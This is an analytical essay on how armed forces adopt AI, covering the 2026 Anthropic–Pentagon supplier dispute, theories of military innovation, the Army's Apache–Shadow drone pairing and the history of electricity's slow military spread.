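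Elbaum's main proposal is for the Pentagon to place staff inside AI companies and pay for a period of exclusive access before a model's public release. A recent executive order already provides for voluntary federal access up to 30 days before release, but a month's head start adds at most a month to the lead. Elbaum accepts that exclusive access only gains time, and also wants the Pentagon to get faster at testing models, adapting them with its own data and connecting them to its systems. Those improvements look more valuable than early access, because adoption lags could easily run to many months.

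### Is software hard to imitate?

Technological leads would last longer than this if Gilli and Gilli's point about the industrial base behind advanced weapons also applied to AI. Horowitz extended their work to AI in the second scenario. Many parts of an advanced military system are not for sale, some of the knowledge is classified, and integrating algorithms with a force's other equipment may be hard enough to deter many states.

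The argument works poorly for the model itself. A language model's answers are good training data for another model, whereas watching a fighter jet fly teaches an engineer little about how to cast its turbine blades. A spy who steals the weights has a perfect copy. Copies trained on a model's answers, known as distilled copies, are imperfect and may fail on tasks the copier never thought to ask about. But near-equivalents of American models have appeared within months, while other countries took decades to build stealth aircraft.

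It works much better for the hardware that models run on. Chips are among the most complex manufactured objects, and Chinese companies were still renting foreign ones four years after the first export ban. It also partly applies to the military systems that use a model. As Horowitz noted, a drone swarm has to reorganise itself when the enemy shoots part of it down, a problem commercial software may never face. A state that can download a model in an afternoon may still lack the sensors, secure networks and weapons to connect it to, or the engineers that a strong civilian industry would supply.

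### Private companies as suppliers

Armed forces have often owned their most important technology, or at least commissioned it. The US government ran the project that built the atomic bomb. It also paid for the development of stealth aircraft, and the companies that built them had no other buyer for them. A government that is the only customer can dictate what the product does and how to use it.

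AI companies have plenty of other customers. Horowitz observed in 2018 that some of them, such as DeepMind, refused to work with militaries at all. Google worked on Project Maven, the drone-video programme, but let the contract lapse after its employees protested. A $200 million contract is worth less than a day of Alphabet's capital spending, so a government has little leverage over a supplier that size when it threatens to take its business elsewhere. Anthropic is smaller, but it also refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and the government responded with legal powers that went well beyond cancelling a contract.

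### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. The usage policy for that version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with the model or block any use of it.

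In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

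Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing laws, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. It also regarded the two limits as part of its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

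The Pentagon's central reason was its view that elected leaders and the law set the limits on military force, and that a company adding its own limits is claiming a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude during an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

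Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats imply Anthropic is both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

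On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The formal designation followed on March 3.

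The Pentagon used two powers, the first of which Congress created to address the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert sensitive computer systems. Michael's four-page justification therefore warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In court, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government then argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. But on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

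A lesser risk, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that a company can decline to supply the next version of its model if it dislikes how a customer uses the current one. The deployed model stays the same, but it falls behind within months. A military that has built its systems around one company's models is exposed to that decision, even if the company's motives are honourable. This is a good reason to have several suppliers, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

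Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin ruled largely for the company. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, denied it due process, and exceeded its authority under the 2010 law on supply-chain risk. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI supplier it liked.

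But the government won the case in Washington, D.C., which concerned a 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the designation. Those two formed the majority that upheld it on September 25, holding that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

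On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

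The government kept some ties with Anthropic. Lin's order describes White House talks in April about the company's newer model, Mythos, and cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### From one supplier to eight

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from other companies on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported seven companies that morning: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX (which now includes xAI). It added Oracle later that day. All of them agreed to "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Michael has since told Vincent that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind.

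"One to eight" somewhat overstates the change. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was already using tools from OpenAI and SpaceX. The eight companies also supply different things. Nvidia mainly makes chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter here largely for their data centres. Only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have an established record of building models near the frontier, so the Pentagon has perhaps three real alternatives to Claude.

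Still, the Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. On September 10, a few days after its own 180-day deadline, Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. That included the Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon, which had switched months earlier. He also said users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. If the 90% figure is roughly right, a frontier model is easier to replace than a jet engine, which gives each supplier less power over the Pentagon, at least while its competitors are about as good and accept the Pentagon's terms. But switching requires more testing, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new version of a model before they approve it for operations.

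Outsiders can't tell exactly what terms the eight companies accepted. In a July 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual limits on misuse. A company may have privately negotiated restrictions, or it may have none.

Few other governments could have done what the Pentagon did. A state with no frontier developers of its own can rent an American model, but then the company and Washington both have some say over its access. Or it can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. Nobody can take that model away, but it will be some months behind the best models, and the state has to trust training it did not supervise.

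## Why armed services resist some uses of AI and accept others

A military that has paid for a frontier model and secured its supply still has to get its officers to use it. Those officers belong to branches with their own budgets, schools and routes to promotion, and a new tool can help one branch while making another less important. Scholars of military innovation have four main accounts of how a service changes despite these competing interests, and they disagree mostly about who has to push for the change.

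### Civilians or senior officers

Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* that armed services seldom change much unless outsiders make them. Officers earn promotion by mastering the current way of fighting, and a new doctrine makes some of that mastery obsolete. Civilian leaders usually leave doctrine to the officers, but when a foreign threat grows, they examine the war plans more closely and may intervene. Because civilians lack technical knowledge, they depend on "mavericks", officers willing to break with their service's view.

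Posen's best example is British air defence. The Royal Air Force (RAF) of the 1930s favoured bombers, but as Germany rearmed, ministers began to worry about whether Britain could survive a first attack. In December 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister for coordinating defence, recommended giving priority to fighters, which were also cheaper. By the Battle of Britain in 1940, the RAF had a working system of radar stations, control rooms and fighter squadrons. Posen's maverick in this case is Hugh Dowding, who ran Fighter Command.

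Stephen Rosen rejected this account in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argued that the RAF had been working on air defence since the First World War, that Dowding was a well-established senior officer, and that ministers only sped the work up. Rosen thinks mavericks rarely achieve much because they can't protect their followers' careers. In his view, change begins when respected senior officers decide that war itself is changing. They then create a path to high rank for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting. This is slow because a captain takes about twenty years to become a general.

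One of Rosen's cases is the US Army's adoption of the helicopter. In 1954 General James Gavin published an article calling for a cavalry that would move by air. The Army then taught some established colonels and generals to fly, which gave aviation senior leaders without waiting for young pilots to rise through the ranks. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered the Army to rethink its aviation from scratch. A board of officers recommended whole divisions that would move by helicopter, and the first went to Vietnam in 1965.

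McNamara's order seems to support Posen's emphasis on civilian intervention. Rosen replies that the officers who wrote the recommendation had spent years preparing it. The Army also distrusted the Air Force's willingness to support ground troops and wanted its own aircraft, which fits explanations based on rivalry between the services. Because the case is consistent with all three explanations, it can't be used to choose between them.

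### Rivalry and culture

Harvey Sapolsky and Owen Coté, who both studied the missile submarine, argue that a service will take up ideas it would otherwise ignore when it fears losing money or a mission to a rival service. In the mid-1950s, the Air Force's bombers dominated American nuclear strategy. The Navy set up a special office for ballistic missiles in 1955 and at first had to share the Army's Jupiter, a large liquid-fuelled missile that was awkward to carry on a ship. It then left Jupiter to build Polaris, a smaller solid-fuelled missile, and sent the first Polaris submarine on patrol in November 1960. Many naval officers had worried that Polaris would take money from the rest of the fleet.

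Rivalry between services also helps civilians, because each service has a reason to expose the weak points in the other's claims. Merging duplicate programmes under one office saves money, but it also removes the competition that made the services move quickly.

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) starts instead from what officers believe. In 1928 the French parliament cut conscription to one year, largely because the left distrusted a long-service professional army. French officers were convinced that one-year conscripts could only fight defensively and under tight control, so they built a defensive doctrine. Kier argues that the short term of service did not require this, since officers in other armies thought such soldiers could attack. The case directly challenges Posen, because civilians intervened over a domestic fear rather than the German threat, and the army's own beliefs determined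 the resulting doctrine.

Adamsky's comparison of how three countries handled precision weapons extends the argument from services to nations. Americans built the weapons before they had a theory of what the weapons meant for warfare. If that habit persists, the US military will use AI tools widely well before it agrees on what they are for. Cultural accounts explain well why the same equipment ends up in different roles, but they are weaker at prediction because they risk the same circular reasoning as Horowitz's theory.

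Applied to AI, the four accounts give different forecasts:

| Account | What starts a change | Forecast for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | Political leaders alarmed by a threat | Adoption speeds up when leaders intervene and slackens when their attention moves on | Services reorganise around AI without political pressure |
| New careers (Rosen) | Respected senior officers who open a path to high rank | New ways of fighting with AI take fifteen to twenty years | Lasting new combat units appear without new careers |
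| Rivalry (Coté, Sapolsky) | Fear of losing money or missions to another service | Services race to own drones and battle software, and consolidation slows them | A single command innovates faster than competing services did |
| Culture (Kier, Adamsky) | Beliefs about the proper way to fight | Each service uses AI to do its favourite job better | Very different services settle on the same uses |

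Frontier AI is too new to have tested any of these forecasts, but they already matter because they imply different policies. A government needs a determined defence secretary if Posen is right, but should look at its promotion boards if Rosen is.

### Sustaining and disruptive uses of AI

The four accounts agree that resistance tends to arise where a change threatens somebody's role. In his theory, Horowitz asks whether an innovation disrupts a force's critical task or the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. He expected the military to accept Project Maven's image analysis because it threatened no high-status job. Few officers had built a career on watching drone video. The military did accept it, and Maven later became central to American targeting in the war with Iran.

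Horowitz's contrasting example is the X-47B, an experimental Navy drone. It landed on an aircraft carrier by itself in 2013 and refuelled in flight in 2015, both difficult tasks for human pilots. The Navy never funded a combat version. In 2016 it dropped its plans for a carrier drone that could scout and strike, and asked for a tanker instead. The tanker, now called the MQ-25, refuels crewed fighters, so the Navy replaced a disruptive use with a sustaining one that relies on much the same technology.

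Status was probably only one of the reasons. The Navy badly wanted back the fighters it was using as tankers, and a stealthy strike drone would have cost far more than a tanker drone. But cost and need do not explain why the Navy agreed so much more easily on a drone that supported pilots than on one that did their job.

The Pentagon's current AI strategy contains both kinds of use. Its leading projects include the GenAI.mil platform, software agents for managing battles, and AI-powered swarms. Chat assistants, such as those on GenAI.mil, are the easiest of these for a service to accept, because an officer who uses one to draft a memo in ten minutes keeps the same job, rank and prospects. If status is the only obstacle, assistants should spread about as fast as the Pentagon can hand out accounts.

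AI agents are harder to classify because their effect depends on what people allow them to do. An agent that orders spare parts or processes travel claims mostly replaces work that nobody built a career on. An agent that does the work of half a headquarters section could reduce the section chief's standing, which depends partly on the section's size. An administrator can move the same software from one category to the other by changing its permissions. Resistance may therefore take the form of access restrictions more than open opposition, and those restrictions will be hard to distinguish from ordinary security rules.

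AI planning tools affect commanders and their staffs differently. A commander who receives several workable plans within minutes benefits and still makes the decision. The majors and lieutenant colonels who now write those plans have more to lose, and many of them see a planning post as a step towards command. A reasonable guess is that commanders will ask for these tools, and that staffs will use them to check and format plans before letting them propose any. Nobody has published evidence that could test this properly.

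Whether armed services accept an autonomous weapon depends mainly on whether it assists a crew or replaces one. Steckler (2026) points out in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that American weapons have for decades recognised targets automatically and steered themselves in the last moments of flight. Those functions make a pilot's missile better. Air forces will probably also accept drones that fly as wingmen to a crewed fighter. A drone that competes with the fighter for money and pilots' posts is likely to meet the same resistance as the X-47B.

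Officers also resist AI for reasons unrelated to status. Steckler reports that in 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about relying on it in combat. The update threatened nobody's career, but the captain had no doctrine or training to guide the decision while missiles were arriving. The distinction between sustaining and disruptive innovation helps predict who will object to a use of AI, but not whether the objection is sound.

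### The Apache and the Shadow

The US Army's attempt to pair attack helicopters with drones shows how this works inside one branch over almost twenty years. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who now studies AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, gives his fullest account of it in the War on the Rocks article *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (2026).

The Army's teaming of helicopters with drones began well. In 2006 an aviation brigade in Iraq teamed AH-64 Apache helicopters with Task Force ODIN, a unit that flew armed and unarmed drones. The drones watched continuously for people planting roadside bombs, and the helicopters or armed drones attacked them. Soldiers kept modifying the equipment, for example by fitting drones to relay radio signals where no ground tower could reach. A.T. Ball, the colonel who commanded the brigade, counted a mission as successful if it killed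 the enemy without American casualties. Ball told Steckler that missions succeeded 80% of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95% when they worked as a team. These figures come from the unit's own commander, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but pilots who were there also remember the teaming as a glimpse of the future.

Ball passed the lessons on to Army leaders, who did not build on them. They returned to drones about eight years later because the Army was retiring its small scout helicopter, the OH-58D Kiowa Warrior, and needed another way to find targets for its Apaches. It chose the RQ-7 Shadow, an unarmed drone that infantry brigades had used for years, and in 2014 began placing Shadows and Apaches in the same squadrons.

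The choice was defensible at the time. War on the Rocks' *A Bleak Future for Army Aviation?*, an earlier defence of the plan, notes that the Army had already failed three times to buy a new scout helicopter. One of those attempts, the Comanche, cost nearly $7 billion. The Shadow was available and familiar, cost less than an armed drone, and could send live video to an Apache's cockpit.

But the Army had changed the Shadow drone's role. In Iraq, commanders had assigned whichever aircraft suited the mission. Now the Shadow was there to support the Apache helicopter, scouting ahead and marking targets while the Apache fired from behind cover. One officer in the first such squadron to deploy described the aim as giving Shadow operators "a gun pilot mentality". Steckler observes that nobody was asking whether the gun pilots should change their own mentality.

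The Shadow also performed poorly in its new role. It took a long time to launch, while Apache crews trained to leave at a moment's notice. It needed a runway, could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely, and was so loud that people compared it to a flying lawnmower. Poorly placed antennas disrupted the connection to the cockpit, and Apache crews were already too busy to troubleshoot it. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, recalled that infantry units had valued the aircraft for surveillance, but aviators saw it as a liability.

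The drone crews had little standing to fix any of this. Officers with degrees led the helicopter platoons, and experienced warrant officers (technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers) flew the helicopters. The Shadows were flown by enlisted soldiers with less training and lower pay, led by warrant officers who did not need to have operated a drone. The two groups trained at opposite ends of the country. When a Shadow crashed, its unit investigated almost as it would for a crewed helicopter, which discouraged anyone from testing the aircraft's limits.

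Some squadrons left their Shadows at home when they deployed to the Middle East, but the Army kept going. Steckler says superiors blamed poor results on weak leadership or lack of effort, and junior leaders reported progress because the Army rewards people who persist and succeed. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly because it was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of gunnery. The squadron did this only by arranging the exercise around the Shadow's limits. Late in 2024, months after the Army announced the Shadow's retirement, its aviation journal was still publishing praise of the pairing. The programme ended in 2025, after hundreds of millions of dollars in spending.

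Steckler concludes from this that the Pentagon's culture resists new methods and prefers to add new systems to old ways of working, but that once the Pentagon has committed to a change, wise or not, it clings to the change instead of adjusting. The same incentives are behind both faults, because the safe course for an officer is to support the current plan. Before the decision, an officer takes a risk by proposing something new, and afterwards by saying that it doesn't work.

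Steckler was a participant, and most of the aviators he interviewed share his view. The Shadow may instead have failed because it was a poor aircraft, in which case a better one would have caught on. Steckler partly agrees, since he thinks the idea needed a drone designed to reduce the pilots' workload. But this does not explain why the Army took ten years to act on faults its crews had noticed early.

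Rosen's account fits this history well, because the Army gave drone operators no route to senior rank and so nobody influential had a stake in their success. The helicopter officers who had once needed protection from the rest of the Army had themselves become the establishment, and their branch now controlled all of the Army's drone programmes. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who led the branch's training centre, was unusually plain about the motive when he argued against buying many more drones, warning that "you start taking away from manned platforms".

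Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Angle of Attack* reports that the Army has since cut half the Apache formations in each division's aviation brigade, along with pilots' posts, while giving priority to drones. Steckler puts the total at 6,500 aviation positions over two years. Some officers think this goes too far. A retired tank officer argues in Small Wars Journal that masses of cheap drones cannot replace helicopters that operate from rough ground and adapt to many missions. Major General Clair Gill, a later head of the aviation centre, has cautioned against reading too much into Ukraine. They may be right, since one war is limited evidence, but their position also protects aviators' jobs, so outsiders need evidence from exercises and combat to judge it.

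The Pentagon's strategy orders units to become "AI-first", and many will report that they have. Whether a unit takes an AI tool along when it doesn't have to is a better sign of adoption than user counts or glowing reviews, which would have made the Shadow look like a success too.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is now trying to build an organisation in which unmanned systems are not secondary to the work of another branch. The effort concerns drones and robots more than language models, so it tests the accounts of military innovation on the most disruptive uses of AI but provides little evidence about office work.

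The idea of a separate command for robotic warfare came partly from Congress. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included one, led by a four-star general, in its version of the annual defence bill, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee preferred this to creating a new service or leaving the matter to the existing ones. An official cited lessons from Replicator, a Pentagon project begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. According to Steckler, Replicator had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. Its funding came through the services' budgets, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft.

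Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth promised it "service-like authorities" and said each military department would introduce job specialties and career paths for autonomy. A team called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat French knights, has a year to prepare for the command.

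*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of November 30 that set deadlines for carrying out the announcement. The team was to direct the services on robotics careers by December 4, discuss the command's powers with Congress by December 31, and nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. The command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. The memo suggests that the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law.

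So far this appears to fit Posen's account, because a civilian leader, Hegseth, has gone around the normal hierarchy, citing the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. The team's chief executive is Owen West, a Marine veteran who once traded energy at Goldman Sachs, and its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. On Rosen's account, the project has a weakness because neither man sits on the boards that choose generals and admirals, and a successor to Hegseth could drop it before anyone has built a career on it.

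Funding is another weakness. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds are to come from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by simple majority, and that its passage is in doubt. The rivalry account also gives analysts reason to watch the services closely, since *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each will set up its own component of the command. The Army moved within a day. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) describes an October 1 memo that orders a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and puts one office in charge of buying the Army's priority systems. The Army may be obeying Hegseth, whose guidance the memo cites, or making an early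 bid for control of this work. If the components compete to produce better drones, Sapolsky and Coté would expect the command to benefit.

Critics doubt that drones should have their own command. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, said in an article carried by Common Dreams that many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, which makes central control a poor fit. The Army's record with earlier machines shows that it can fail both by separating a new technology from existing arms and by subordinating it to them. An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's journal, argues that the Army developed aircraft too independently between the world wars and treated tanks too much as helpers for existing arms. The criticism about tanks also applies to the Shadow drone. Modern War Institute's *The Future of Drones in the US Army*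 uses the French and German experience with tanks to argue for a separate unmanned branch within the Army, whose units would still train and fight alongside those of other branches.

There is some evidence on careers, but not much. The Navy created a robotics specialty for enlisted sailors in February 2024, and *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating* (Correll, 2024) describes the first group as "small and selective". On October 2, 2026, ten warrant officers graduated from the Army's first course for robotics technicians. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the course as a pilot that the rest of the Army is considering. Hundreds of soldiers moved into space operations at about the same time (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*). Steckler expects the Army's robotics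 programme to be too small, because its graduates will serve only at brigade level and above.

None of these jobs yet leads to the top ranks. Enlisted sailors and warrant officers can become indispensable experts, but they do not normally become admirals or generals. The closest precedent for the new Autonomous Warfare Command is US Special Operations Command, which Congress imposed on reluctant services in the 1980s. It has its own budget and buys its own equipment, but the services still promote its officers. If the new command has the same arrangement, it could open on time in October 2027 and still leave ambitious officers with good reason to stay in helicopters, ships and tanks. Rosen's account will not get a fair test until the 2030s, when promotion boards will have to decide whether officers who have spent their careers with unmanned systems should command combat brigades.

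## Why general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and whether AI will

Slow careers are only part of the problem. A theory that Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe published in 2021 implies that even a military full of enthusiasts would need decades to get most of the benefit from AI, because so many other things would also have to change. Ding was then a doctoral student at Oxford, where Dafoe directed a research centre on AI governance. They drew on economists' work on steam, electricity and computers, a literature that scholars of military innovation had mostly ignored.

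### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

Economists largely agree that a technology must meet three conditions to be general-purpose. It has to keep improving long after its invention. It also has to be pervasive, meaning that many industries use it for many different jobs. Screws don't qualify because nearly every industry uses them only to fasten things together. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft engines, which have kept improving but do too few different jobs. Finally, most of the gains have to come from complementary changes, the new machines, skills and ways of working that people develop around the technology.

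The need for complementary changes causes the delay, and the electrification of factories is the standard example. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The real gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine, which let owners rearrange the factory floor to suit the work, but they also needed better machine tools and power from central stations. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Their full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about fifty years after the first industrial dynamos (electric generators).

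The transistor shows that even an industry that badly wants a technology can be slow to use it. Bell Labs developed the transistor largely for the telephone business. Within ten years, makers of computers and hearing aids were using it, but the telephone industry took much longer.

A headquarters that gives every officer a chatbot but otherwise works as before is much like a factory that replaced only its engine.

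### What the theory predicts for armed forces

Ding and Dafoe compare the branches and units of a military to the industries of a country. They predict that a general-purpose technology will affect military power broadly, more through many modest improvements than through any single weapon. It will also have an indirect effect by making civilian factories more productive, which lets a country build more weapons. They expect the largest effects to come late, and they expect the technology to favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it, because civilians have most of the money, engineers and practical experience.

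The prediction about civilian industry conflicts with Horowitz's scenario in which commercial AI spreads quickly and early leads fade. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army that acquires one dynamo has not adopted electricity. They disagree less than it seems, because Horowitz was mainly describing access to algorithms, while Ding and Dafoe mean the skilled use of a technology throughout a force. Models could spread between countries in months even if skilled use took decades.

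They also qualify adoption capacity theory. A force's money and organisational capital still affect whether it adopts a particular use of AI, but the requirements differ between uses, just as a navy needed more to adopt radio than searchlights. A strong civilian industry helps with all the uses. If they are right, it makes little sense to look for a single date by which a military will have "adopted AI".

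Such varied effects are hard to foresee. Many commentators around 1900 expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon, and a 1911 magazine imagined that by 1950 waves of electricity would destroy everything in their path for hundreds of miles. Experts did little better. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried about rumours of a German death ray, consulted the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought such a weapon unlikely and was working instead on radio detection, which became radar.

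Ding and Dafoe conclude that autonomous weapons get too much attention, and that AI will matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and similar work. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that nobody can foresee the effects of a general-purpose technology. The history is a reason to be humble in making predictions about AI weapons, but it can't show that they will matter less than AI's other uses.

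### How electricity spread through armed forces

The first practical dynamos date from the early 1870s. Some military uses of electricity spread quickly. The French used searchlights against the Prussian army besieging Paris in 1870–71, and other countries soon copied them. The dates Ding and Dafoe collected show that most uses took longer.

| Use | First in service | Widespread | Years between |
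|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in the British navy | 1900 | 1914, as a "patchy" global network | 14 |
| Radio in military aircraft | 1916–1918 | 1938, in the German air force | About 20 |
| Electric firing of guns in the British navy | Early 1870s | 1914, on half the battle fleet | About 40 |

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had been free to make their own decisions at sea, and radio allowed officials on land to give them orders. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Woodrow Wilson to complete the change. Ding and Dafoe compare this with the redesign of factories, but officers were also clearly defending their status, as older accounts of military innovation would have predicted. We can't tell from this case how much of the delay came from the need to reorganize and how much from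 officers' resistance.

Armed forces also had to find people with electrical skills. In 1890 Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians. The United States got one in 1898, during the war with Spain, when a vice president of General Electric formed it from volunteers. In 1942 Britain created a corps to maintain electrical and mechanical equipment, and by May 1945 it had 158,000 members. Heinrich Hertz discovered the property of radio waves that radar relies on in 1888, but radar became important only in the Second World War. By 1960 electrical installations made up 30% of the cost of a British warship.

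Electricity's indirect effect appeared in the factories. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were building 30,000 a year. Electricity was only one reason for this growth, but American officials thought it important enough to restrict civilian use in industrial centres so that war factories would have more.

This evidence establishes that the spread was slow, but how long it took depends heavily on what one counts. The uses in the table took between 14 and 40 years. Ding and Dafoe also give a later example of electric firing, the electrically powered machine guns that the US Army adopted in the 1960s. Those were a different kind of weapon from a battleship's guns, so they provide little evidence of how long armies took to copy navies.

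Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and estimate that, on electricity's timeline, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would give the 2060s. They acknowledge that technology adoption may be speeding up in general. Nobody can test the prediction yet. Armed forces already use AI heavily in some places, but that doesn't refute it, because searchlights, an early military use of electricity, also spread quickly, well before electricity had its largest military effects.

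### Britain, Russia and the submarine

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry matters. British radio intelligence in the First World War broke German codes and tracked German submarines. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the skill to encrypt them properly.

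The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this. It paid for research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Japan sent a delegation in 1877 to study Russia's electric mines, and in 1904 Russia became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in war. But few other Russians had electrical skills, and the country imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

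Russia was also much poorer than Britain, and its officers may have been more hostile to new technology in general. Ding and Dafoe try to rule out both explanations by looking at submarines, which appeared in the same period and were at least as disruptive, but were not a general-purpose technology. If poverty or conservatism had been the main obstacle, Russia should have fallen equally far behind in submarines. But it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, its best classes matched their foreign counterparts, and they operated effectively in the Black Sea.

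The design is clever, but it shows less than Ding and Dafoe would like. The army failed at Tannenberg, while the navy ran the submarines, so the comparison doesn't hold the organisation constant. They do mention in a note that reliance on German radio sets had hampered the navy in 1904–05, which is closer to a like-for-like comparison. Scale is a more serious problem, because a poor country can find good crews for 18 submarines and still be unable to find signallers for a whole army. Russia may therefore have had trouble doing anything on a large scale, rather than with electricity in particular. The submarine fleet also had difficulties, because Russia depended on Germany for its engines and ran short when war broke out.

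The case shows that a country can be first with one use of a technology, or excellent at a few, without adopting it broadly. It is weaker evidence that a country's industry in the specific technology matters more than its general wealth. Even if Ding and Dafoe are right about that, the United States and China both have strong AI industries, so their theory is more useful for predicting how far other countries will fall behind than which of those two will lead.

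Ding has since made diffusion the centre of his work. He calls judging countries by what they invent the "innovation fallacy". In Steckler's summary, a state gains a transformative military advantage from its capacity to spread a technology, not merely from inventing it. For AI, this makes ordinary engineers who can adapt a general model to a particular military job matter more than star researchers. Horowitz had a similar worry about the United States in 2018. He added in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with him and Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, that China might reach the breakthroughs later but adopt them faster.

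### AI as a normal or an abnormal technology

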